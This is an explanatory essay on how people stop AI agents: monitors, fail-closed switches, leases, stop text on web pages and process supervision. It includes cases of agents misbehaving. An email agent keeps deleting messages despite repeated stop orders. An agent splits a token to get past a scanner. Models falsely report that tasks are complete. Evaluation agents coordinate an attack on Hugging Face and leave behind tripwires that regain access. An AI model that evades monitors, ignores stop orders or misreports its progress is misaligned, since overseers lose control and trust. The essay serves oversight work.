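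The alternative is to pause first and decide afterwards. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. Suppose one alert in 20 is real and each takes 30 minutes to examine. For each real case, pausing first then leaves the agent idle for nine and a half hours over false alarms, and prevents 18,000 actions in the real case. This looks worthwhile for agents that can reach the internet. It would look less so if only one alert in 1,000 were real.

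The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, without a person's approval. The decision could then take seconds, but its quality would depend on the monitor, which is often another language model.

### When the switch itself fails

A switch can fail by accident or because someone attacks it. OpenAI designed Control Room to fail closed, so if the service goes down for any reason, the engines deny all requests until it recovers, which stops the agent. If the engines instead produced output whenever Control Room failed to answer, an agent or its accomplice could free a stopped job by disabling Control Room.

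The Insider reports that at launch this default applied only to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

However, one fault in a switch that fails closed can halt every job it covers. A service that works 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes a year, and at 99.9% it is down for nearly nine hours. The switch also gives anyone who wants to disrupt the company's research a single target. Failing closed makes sense where an interruption is safe. A training run can usually wait an hour, but an agent adjusting the pumps in a water plant may leave them in a dangerous state if it stops halfway.

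Failing closed protects against a missing answer but not a wrong one. If Control Room stayed up but lost its record of which jobs it had stopped, it would give them permission again. Failing closed also doesn't protect against a crashed monitor, because no stop order would arrive and the job would keep its permission.

### Leases

A lease deals with the silent monitor by giving the agent permission to run that expires after a fixed time unless something outside the agent renews it. Trains use the same idea in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. A lease still ends the run if the connection fails or the monitor stops working, because nobody has to send a stop order.

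The stored permissions in Control Room also expire, but Control Room gives a new one unless someone has stopped the job, so the job continues by default. Under a stricter lease, the agent would get another minute only after the monitor reported that it had checked the latest steps and found nothing wrong. Without that report, the job would stop.

A lease is a hard stop only if the inference engine or another program outside the agent rejects calls after the lease expires. Instructing a model to stop after a minute is just a stop request.

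Leases end some runs that nobody wanted to stop. An eight-hour run with one-minute leases needs 480 renewals. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, perhaps because a message gets lost, then 1 − 0.9999^480, or 4.7%, of sound runs would end early. A longer lease makes this less likely but lets the agents do more before it expires. The last column below uses the same 100 agents as before.

| Lease | Renewals in eight hours | Sound runs ended early | Most actions before expiry |
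|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 25.0% | 100 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 4.7% | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 0.2% | 18,000 |

With one-minute leases and a second attempt at each renewal, only about one sound run in 208,000 would end early if failures were independent. Real failures tend to happen together, though, and a five-minute outage would make both attempts fail. The operator can reduce the damage by having an expired lease pause the run and save its state, so that it can resume after the outage.

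Who renews the lease also matters. A person who had to approve a run every minute would soon approve it without looking. Sixteen approvals in a working day are more realistic, but each one covers 30 minutes of unsupervised work. Short leases therefore need an automatic monitor, and the renewals provide little control if that monitor approves everything.

### Switches made of text

A website owner can't revoke the credentials of a stranger's agent or cut the power to its machine, so the owner can only put text on a page and hope the agent stops when it reads it. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works.

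They gave web-browsing agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses, and placed the stopping text in the second page each agent opened. The agents ran on several current models, including one whose publisher had removed its safety training. They measured how often an agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, excluding cases where it had already refused the task.

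The two best texts worked a little less than half the time on average. One was a human-written command to stop, and the other came from an automated search for wording that makes a model conclude its task is illegitimate. A notice citing computer-misuse laws worked in fewer than a quarter of cases, and hardly ever on the model without safety training.

Results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all the texts, GPT-5.2 stopped about five times as often as Gemma 4. Every method did worse when the agent's operator had told it in advance to ignore such text. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little. They also made sure every agent saw the text. On a real website, an agent might skip the page or read it in a form that leaves the text out, so stopping rates there would probably be lower.

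The texts also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 normally completed 79% of a set of legitimate tasks, but only 22% with the searched-for text on the page and less than 1% with the handwritten command. If 100 of 10,000 visiting agents were malicious, the searched-for text would stop about 50 of them at once and cause about 5,600 legitimate tasks to fail. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages and bulk exports.

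All of these are stop requests, because each depends on how the model responds. They also work in the same way as the attack on the Portugal researcher, by getting a model to follow instructions it finds on a web page. As developers make agents better at ignoring such instructions, agents will become harder for strangers to hijack and for website owners to stop. A site owner with no other way to stop an agent may still want such text on a payment page, even if it works only half the time. Anyone who controls the runtime or the inference engine can withhold the next call instead.

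## How well models judge when to stop

A counter ends a run at its limit, and an outside switch ends one when someone uses it. Neither can detect whether the electric-car note is finished or whether the Portugal researcher has begun uploading private files. A person watching the run usually can, but people give work to agents so that they don't have to watch. The decision then often falls to a model, either the top model or a monitor. The first view relies on that model's judgement, the second does without it, and the third often needs it to operate the switch. The choice between the three views therefore depends a good deal on how well models judge when to stop.

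### Progress reports checked against the environment

Wang and colleagues, whose survey found that most agent frameworks let the model's output end a run, also tested whether models correctly report their progress on a task. They added one instruction to the telecoms benchmark with the slow connection, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a tag for its current status: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or finished.

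A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system and reading the system's state. It did this before reading the model's tag, so the model's tag couldn't influence the answer. The state doesn't show whether an agent is gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct until the agent had changed something.

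Eleven models attempted all 114 tasks. Four of them supplied the tag at no more than about one checkpoint in ten. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models, oldest first, reported the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

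The last two rows show scores under looser format rules. Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its replies in JSON, a data format the scoring program didn't accept, so it scored zero at every stage under the strict rules. A runtime that looked for the tag just as strictly would not have found it in any reply.

The mid-task reports of the two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, are better signals to continue or stop than their scores of 5.8% and 11.5% suggest. "Ready to act" is the wrong tag for a half-finished job, but it still implies that work remains. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage like this, and the other 10–18% marked the task as finished. This means these two models falsely reported completion at roughly 9–17% of mid-task checkpoints, which is still a lot for a signal that can end a run.

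The errors also clustered within runs. Each of these models got every mid-task report wrong in about two thirds of the runs with two or more mid-task checkpoints, so waiting a turn for the next report would often not have helped.

Astra had the opposite weakness. When a task was complete, it often reported an earlier stage, which would keep a finished run going. It never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints where the task ended with a transfer to a human, or at 42 others where the customer hadn't yet said that the problem was fixed. At the remaining 75, it reported completion 65 times. Astra seems to wait for the customer to confirm the fix, which is often sensible and may add only one more exchange. But Wang and colleagues used keywords to identify the customer's confirmation, and they don't claim that caution explains the pattern.

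Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task than at completion. On the 106 tasks that used the same simulated customer, Opus 5 got 94.7% right mid-task and 63.6% at completion. But it scored 98.8% at completion in a second test with short scripted jobs, so the weakness depends on the setting as well as the model.

### When the remaining work belongs to someone else

The scripted jobs let Wang and colleagues change the circumstances without changing how much work was left. In one experiment, where a model had finished the first of two steps, the researchers removed the tool for the second and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, false reports that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. In a follow-up with eight models that varied the two changes separately, each raised the rate.

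A top model is in much the same position whenever it delegates. If the checker in the electric-car run is still comparing figures with their sources, the top model may have nothing left to do, and "completed" may mean only that its own work is done. Wang and colleagues allow for this reading. But a runtime that ends the run on the word "completed" would deliver the note before the check was finished.

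Asking the model again corrects some mistakes but not others. When models had left out the tag, Wang and colleagues asked them directly for the stage, and 98% of 2,654 answers were correct, although the right answer was always that the agent still needed information. When models had wrongly reported completion, they gave the same wrong answer to a direct question in all 820 cases. Removing the earlier wrong tag from the history barely helped. Having the runtime ask "are you sure?" after a claim of completion may therefore provide very little information.

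### What happens when the signal controls the run

In another experiment, the signal determined whether the run continued. Eight models each attempted 12 scripted two-step tasks six times under each of four rules, for 576 runs per rule.

| What decides | Task completed | Stalled | Ended over a missing tag | Ended on a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tag | 40.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
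| Whether the model requests a tool | 53.8% | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The environment's state, with a plain prompt to continue | 40.8% | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |
| The environment's state, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 18.6% | 0% | 0% |

Under the second rule, the common one in agent software, a message without a tool request ends the model's turn. In 45.5% of runs, the model wrote to the user when it should have acted, the user had nothing to add, and the run stalled with the task unfinished. False claims of completion, the more obvious danger, ended only 1.6% of the runs that used tags.

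In the last two rows, ordinary code checked whether both steps were done and, if they weren't, told the model to continue. This worked far better when the message also told the model to use default values for anything it didn't know. Under the first two rules, the user's messages gave the same permission, so the last row is the fairer comparison with them. Even so, the wording of one message changed the result by 40 percentage points, more than the gap between the best and second-best rules.

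Wang and colleagues don't rank the models, because each name refers to a model together with the settings of the service that ran it. They also don't attribute the 13-point difference between the first two rules to the stopping rule alone, because only the runs with tags included the reporting instructions. They don't explain what goes wrong inside a model, or claim that wrong mid-task reports caused failures on the telecoms tasks.

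They advise checking a progress report against the state of the task wherever code can read that state, and not letting the report alone control the run. This works for a connection that has to reach 200 megabits per second, which code can measure. It helps less with the electric-car note, because no variable in the runtime records whether a comparison of two tax systems is good enough.

### Training a model to stop

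If models judge badly when to stop, developers could train them to judge better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers train groups of agents by rewarding good results. It divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent gets a task, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. The 84 entries in its collection, which runs to 4 May 2026, include training for each of the first four decisions, but none explicitly trains a model to decide when to stop. Instead, runs ended on an outside signal, such as a program confirming the answer, or after a fixed number of steps.

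*Learning to Deliberate*, one of the collected methods, comes fairly close. It trains actions called "persist", "refine" and "concede", but Zhang doesn't count these as an orchestrator's decision to end the run. The collection isn't exhaustive, and companies may train things they don't publish. Zhang notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't publicly disclosed whether coordination between agents is a training target at all for Codex and Claude Code.

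Zhang suggests giving the orchestrator a stop action and rewarding it for the value of the result minus the cost of producing it. Suppose a correct note on electric cars is worth $10, each round of research costs 50 cents, and the chance that the note is correct after one, two, three and four rounds is 60%, 80%, 88% and 91%. The expected net values are then $5.50, $7.00, $7.30 and $7.10. The orchestrator should stop after the third round, because the fourth would cost 50 cents and add only 30 cents of expected value.

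An ordinary training run that stops after two rounds doesn't show what a third would have added. Developers can find out by letting training runs continue past the stop and scoring every round, much as *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* did to compare its rules. Scoring the rounds reliably is harder. If the program or model that grades the notes accepts confident but unfinished work, training will teach the orchestrator to stop when its work looks finished, even if it isn't.

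Wang and colleagues later trained agents to report their progress as a percentage, using a method called RePro (June 2026). They acknowledge that when a task has only a final score, there is no true percentage for each step. In their pilot, asking agents for progress during a task made them perform worse. A runtime could use these percentages to help decide when to stop, but even an accurate percentage wouldn't show whether the remaining work was worth doing.

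This kind of training also addresses waste more directly than harm. The Portugal researcher's upload takes only a few calls, so a reward based on the number of calls would hardly discourage it. The training would have to include harmful runs and penalise the model for continuing them. Even then, it would only make the model better at requesting a stop.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to." The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the runtime replaces earlier parts of a long history with a summary. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her instruction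 was lost in that step.

The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshots show her telling it not to do that at 6:01 p.m., to stop at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it continued to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". The deletion ended only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as she told the agent in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

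Yue recognised the problem within minutes, so she had the judgment that stop authority requires. But her messages only requested a stop, and the one control that worked was a hard stop on a computer in another place. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain word "stop". If they were right, a shorter message might have stopped the agent, though it would have been hard to think of that while watching her email disappear.

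The agent later told Yue that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, which conflicts with her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. But she had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have agreed with her without having kept any record of it. A model's account of why it failed to stop is weak evidence, as is its account of whether it has finished.

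The agent also wrote the rule into a memory file, which compaction doesn't erase. The model is therefore more likely to have the rule in its context next time, but it still has to follow it. Other commenters suggested using a second OpenClaw to monitor the first, which is where the regress argument begins.

The evidence for this case comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and a single case can't show how often agents behave like this. Agents other than OpenClaw also forget instructions on long jobs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

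### Models as monitors

Yue happened to be watching, but developers increasingly use another model to monitor agents that work for hours or days. The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause a long session. It reads the whole sequence of the agent's steps because checks on single steps had failed.

In one case, an agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The agent then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as the program ran, so the scanner never saw the complete token. In its comments, the agent openly described this as a way around the scanner. The scanner's rule worked as written, but a model that read those comments would have had a good chance of noticing the evasion.

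OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI describes everything they missed as low in severity. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

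A monitor of this kind may judge better than the models in the progress tests, because it can look for signs that the agent is crossing a boundary without deciding whether the task is finished, and it can read the agent's commands as well as its reports. Checking claims of success seems to be harder. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Laksh Advani in which language models scored at most 0.65 at telling real successes from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving them the correct specification didn't improve the result. In the one area where a simulator could check the outcome independently, false successes were about ten times rarer.

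The Insider reports that a model at OpenAI now watches the training of all the company's most advanced models and can order Control Room to stop a job, which goes further than pausing a session. OpenAI credits this monitor with detecting the September incident, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot.

Control Room is a hard stop, but if the monitor mistakes a harmful run for a harmless one, it sends no order and Control Room continues to authorise the job. If the monitor makes the opposite mistake, Control Room stops sound work. So the regress ends at the inference engine for enforcement but continues for decisions, because the monitor is a fallible model and someone has to catch its mistakes.

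When OpenAI's monitor for long sessions pauses a session, the user reviews the pause. A monitor that orders stops by itself saves that review time, but nobody checks its decisions before they take effect. With either kind of monitor, nobody reviews the cases it misses.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where harmful runs should be much rarer. Suppose it flags 95% of harmful runs and 1% of sound ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99% of its alarms would be right. But if one run in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 runs it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 95 of those 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be right.

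| Harmful runs | Harmful runs flagged, per 100,000 runs | Sound runs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but a smaller share of its alarms are right as the agents become safer and as it covers more ordinary work. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools. That may well have been wise, but it probably added many more sound runs than harmful ones. Replaying known misbehaviour, as OpenAI did to test its monitor for long sessions, measures how much of it the monitor catches, but not what share of the monitor's alarms would be right in normal use.

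Catching more harmful runs barely raises the 9% of alarms that are correct. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful run would still be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. Cutting false alarms from 1% of sound runs to 0.5% would raise the 9% to 16%, and cutting them to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

The more often a monitor checks a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it checks every half hour for a day and wrongly flags 1% of sound runs at each check, it will flag about 38% of sound runs at some point, provided the mistakes are independent. To wrongly flag only 1% of sound runs over the whole day, it could make a mistake in only about one check in 4,800.

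A second monitor can help by reviewing the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms are right. But if the same features mislead both monitors and the second confirms half of the false alarms, only about 15% of the confirmed alarms are right. In both cases the pair misses 10 harmful runs in 100, compared with 5 for the first monitor alone, because a stop now requires both monitors to be right.

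A monitor with low reliability can still be useful, because its two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose each false alarm pauses a sound run and costs $5 in delay. The 999 false alarms then cost $4,995, which is worth paying if each of the 95 harmful runs would otherwise have done more than about $53 of damage. If each false alarm instead ends the run and loses $200 of work, the break-even point rises to about $2,100. The same monitor could therefore reasonably have the power to pause a research job but not to destroy it.

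Someone also has to review the paused runs. At half an hour each, 1,094 alarms take 547 hours, and reviewers who find that ten out of eleven were false may begin to dismiss them quickly. OpenAI says its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned them to interrupt less without weakening them. If the threshold for an alarm is raised, the monitor interrupts less but usually misses more harm. To reduce both false alarms and missed harm, it needs better information or judgement. Without published figures on false alarms, outsiders can't tell how well OpenAI has managed this.

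### Matching the judge to the question

"Should this run stop?" contains several questions, and no single judge is good at all of them.

| Question | Suitable judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has the run used up its calls, money or time? | Fixed rule | Ignores the quality of the work |
| Does the result meet a measurable condition? | Fixed rule that reads the environment | Someone must be able to write the condition down |
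| Do these permitted steps add up to something forbidden? | Model that reads the whole run | Misses and false alarms at rates that are seldom published |
| Is another round of research likely to help? | Model that has read the findings | May mistake finished-looking work for finished work |
| Is this what the user wanted? | The user | May be away, or may have read only a summary |
| How much delay is an avoided harm worth? | The user or operator, in advance | Hard to estimate before anything has gone wrong |

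A fixed rule is best when its condition is exactly what matters. Code can compare a connection speed with 200 megabits per second every time, and no argument from a model will change the result. The token scanner shows the limit of this approach, because its rule covered only complete tokens, while its purpose was to keep the agent away from files it had no permission to use.

People are best placed to judge what they want, and Yue recognised without a monitor that her inbox was being emptied against her wishes. They are much worse at paying continuous attention, particularly when there are hundreds of agents and most alarms are false. But a person can still set the rules for doubtful cases beforehand. Under OpenAI's August rule for critical alerts, for example, doubt that remains after half an hour counts in favour of stopping.

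Models can read everything a run produces and detect connections that nobody wrote a rule for, so they are useful for raising an alarm and for suggesting that a job is finished or no longer worth continuing. The evidence on progress reports gives little reason to extend a run past its budget based on a model's report that all is well, or to accept its report that the job is finished when a program could have checked.

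## Whether a stop reaches everything the top model started

Much of the run may continue even if the right person orders a stop at the right moment and the runtime ends the top model at once. The sub-agents run in their own loops, and some of the work they have started no longer needs a model.

Suppose a company uses an agent to move 10,000 customers to a new price plan. The top model has three sub-agents. The first has started a script that changes the customers' records one at a time. The second has handed an email about the new prices to an outside mail service, which will send it in ten minutes. The third has scheduled a job on a cloud provider's computers to issue invoices at 2 a.m. After the script has changed 6,000 records, someone notices that the prices are wrong and kills the top model.

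If the runtime ends only the top model's loop, the sub-agents keep working as orphans, with no parent to receive their reports. Ending all four loops prevents new decisions, but it doesn't affect the script, the email or the cloud job.

| What the operator does | Database script | Email | Cloud job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the top model's loop | Continues | Goes out | Runs |
| Withholds all model output | Continues | Goes out | Runs |
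| Kills the runtime | May continue as a separate process | Goes out | Runs |
| Revokes the run's credentials | May continue on a connection it already has | Goes out | Runs, unless it needs the same credentials |
| Blocks the agent's network | Can make no more changes | Goes out | Runs |
| Cuts the power to the agent's machine | Ends | Goes out | Runs |
| Separate action needed | Restore the changed records | Delete it from the queue | Delete it from the schedule |

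Almost none of these switches affect the email or the cloud job, because both have left the agent's machine. Someone has to delete the email within ten minutes and the job before 2 a.m., which they can do only if they know both exist. The database now holds 6,000 new prices and 4,000 old ones. If the script had made all its changes in one transaction, the database would have discarded them when the script lost its connection, and there would be nothing to restore.

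Once an email has gone out, the company can only send a correction. The engineering blog tianpan.co recommends sorting tools in advance by whether the system can reverse their effects, only offset them (by refunding a charge, for example) or do neither. The person who connects a tool should also write the action that undoes it, because a model with fifty tools can't be relied on to work out how to undo each one. The runtime should record every tool call in a permanent ledger before making it, because the top model's own list of what it has done can be lost in a crash or be wrong.

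The same blog describes a way to leave less to undo. A tool prepares its action but checks that the run still has permission before carrying it out. In the example, the company could hold the email in its own queue and check the run's status just before sending it, and the cloud job could make the same check at 2 a.m. A stop would then reach both without anyone having to remember them. OpenAI's Control Room makes this kind of check before a model produces output, while the blog's check comes before the work affects anything outside. However, someone has to build the blog's check into every tool.

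### How a stop can travel down the tree

Orphaned programs were a problem for programmers long before agents existed. On Unix-like operating systems, such as Linux, a program doesn't automatically end when the program that started it does. The system assigns the orphan a new parent and lets it continue, so the database script can keep running after the runtime has ended.

One remedy is the process group. A new program normally joins its parent's group, and an operator can send one signal to every program in the group. Programs can ignore the ordinary signal to terminate, but not the stronger kill signal. But a program can leave its group, and programs designed to run in the background often do. Linux has a stricter version called a control group, which a program can't leave without the necessary permission. Killing the control group stops every program on the machine that belongs to the run,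 however many generations down, but it doesn't reach the mail service or the cloud provider.

Structured concurrency is a programming rule that no task may outlive the block of code that started it. Python's task groups follow this rule. A block that starts three tasks can't finish until all three have, and if someone cancels the block, Python cancels the tasks and waits for them to end. A runtime could treat each sub-agent's loop as a task inside its parent's loop, so that cancelling the top model's loop would cancel every loop below it. The cancellation goes to the runtime's code, so a model can't keep its loop running by requesting another search.

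The rule prevents orphans, but it doesn't set a time by which the run will end. Code that runs as a task usually notices a cancellation only at certain points, and badly written code may catch the cancellation and carry on, which leaves the parent waiting indefinitely.

Erlang, a programming language Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, adds a time limit. Erlang programs are often organised as supervision trees, in which supervisors start, restart and stop the workers and other supervisors below them. To shut down, a supervisor goes through its children in the reverse of the order in which it started them and signals each to stop. By default, it kills a worker that hasn't stopped within five seconds.

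Supervisors also limit restarts, by default to one in five seconds. If another crash occurs within that time, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself, leaving the supervisor above to handle the failure. These limits multiply with depth, as separate turn caps do. With three levels of supervisors, a worker that always crashes immediately will start 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times before the whole tree stops. If each supervisor allowed five restarts, the worker would start 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times.

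An Erlang supervisor applies a fixed rule to crashes, which are easy to detect. It doesn't judge the quality of the work, so the top supervisor needs no better judgement than the others. But a sub-agent that keeps searching online for a tax rate that isn't there hasn't crashed, so it would never trigger the restart limit. Supervision trees therefore help much more with enforcing a stop than with deciding whether to stop.

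Automatic restarts can also undo a stop. If an operator kills a sub-agent directly, its supervisor may treat this as a crash and start a replacement. Many cloud services restart failed programs too. The operator therefore has to stop both the sub-agent and whatever would restart it.

### Abrupt and orderly stops

Erlang's five seconds give a worker time to finish what it is doing. Designers of industrial machines also have to decide whether a stop should allow such time. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

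Cutting the power isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for a long time after the power is cut, while a powered brake could stop it in seconds.

Killing the price-plan script is a category 0 stop, and it leaves the database half changed. In an orderly stop, the script would finish its current record and save its place, and the runtime would delete the queued email and the scheduled job before shutting down. Suppose this takes 30 seconds and saves an engineer four hours of repairs at $100 an hour. The orderly stop is then better if the run does less than $400 of further damage in that time, or about $13 a second. Wrong prices that nobody will use before morning do much less. But if the agent is sending private files to a stranger, 30 seconds may be far too long.

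An abrupt stop does the most harm when leaving an action half done is worse than finishing it or never starting it. For example, a payment may have left one account without reaching the other, or a program may have deleted the old copy of a file before writing the new one.

An orderly stop shouldn't depend on the models, though. If the runtime prompts them to finish up, a faulty model gets more turns and a warning that the run is about to end. It is safer to withhold model output immediately, let ordinary code finish or reverse the commands already under way, and have the operating system kill whatever is left after a deadline. This may lose a half-written report that a model could have completed in one more turn, but that loss seems acceptable when the models are the reason for stopping.

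### The Hugging Face incident

All these methods assume that the agents have a common parent, but the agents that in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had none. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate run, and intended to keep them isolated from one another.

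Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their more detailed figures are estimates.

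The agents developed a kind of hierarchy. One agent, which gave itself a name beginning with PHASEONE (OpenAI redacted the rest), assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. But PHASEONE hadn't started any of these agents. In a call tree they would all be separate roots, so a runtime that ended PHASEONE and everything below it would have left the others running.

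An unplanned event came close to testing this. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues don't know. By that morning, every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified was gone. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, but the attack continued without those coordinators. According to OpenAI, agents were still changing a private code repository at Hugging Face on 13 July. The fall in activity can't be attributed to the loss of the coordinators alone, because many other agents ended with them and the attack had produced little that the agents could use.

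Some of the agents' work outlasted them as well. Several agents set up automatic tripwires that sent information to the board after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. These leftovers were like the 2 a.m. invoice job, except that nobody at OpenAI had a list of them.

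OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how long the response took.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or stopped |
|---|---|
| 26 May or thereabouts | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI responders take a compromised service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
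| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the active ExploitGym runs and blocks new ones |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it |
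| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The earliest failures were in deciding whether to stop. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and June. On 27 June its staff considered stopping the run but advised against it. They stopped the tests on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board on 8 July.

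Stopping the models was also difficult. On 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. OpenAI stopped the active tests shortly after it began investigating the 19 July alert, but it didn't find the last version of the model until 29 July. According to Axios, advanced AI systems are generally hard to stop because they run across many computers and can't be shut off from a single point.

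When agents have no common parent, responders have to select them by something else they share, and each choice is incomplete. Stopping only the main model would have missed the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. Stopping ExploitGym alone would have covered both models but left them running in other jobs. Closing the message board alone would have left the agents free to create another. OpenAI eventually combined such measures, and it is developing tools to halt work across the company by workload, type of agent or evaluation task.

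Control Room's job identifiers would need the right labels before responders could use them to stop everything the top model started. One identifier can cover a whole call tree, but 1,200 separate runs could have 1,200 identifiers, and responders would need a way to find them all.

A broad stop requires less information than a precise one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a UK institute responded to unauthorised activity during its own model tests by ending the tests, quarantining the affected environments and, later the same day, disabling all users' access to the models. Disabling access interrupted people who had nothing to do with the incident, but nobody had to work out which agents were involved. OpenAI also chose a broad stop when it decided on 25 July, six days after the alert, to stop all training and inference for the main model.

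### What governments advise

After several incidents of this sort, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, saying that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC adds that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that the organisation may also need to restrict network access and cut the connection between the agents and the systems that run their models. The NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

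In the price-plan example, those measures would stop the script and any further decisions, but not the email or the cloud job. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that last as short a time as possible, which may help with the job. If the credentials the job needs expire at midnight, it will fail at 2 a.m. even if everyone has forgotten about it. Expiring credentials can't recall the email, because it has already left the company.

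In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary guide on 16 October. It covers incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", now the federal government's official term for AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. They also recommend preserving the model's weights and environment as far as an investigation needs them. That is a reason to avoid cutting the power when a narrower stop would be enough.

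National Law Review's guide *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* deals more directly than the NCSC's advice with what an agent leaves behind. It recommends that operators restrict the ways an agent could arrange for code to relaunch or reopen access later. Before restarting any agents, operators should also confirm that their monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. This step would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its tests, although a routine check might not have revealed that agents could build another message board.

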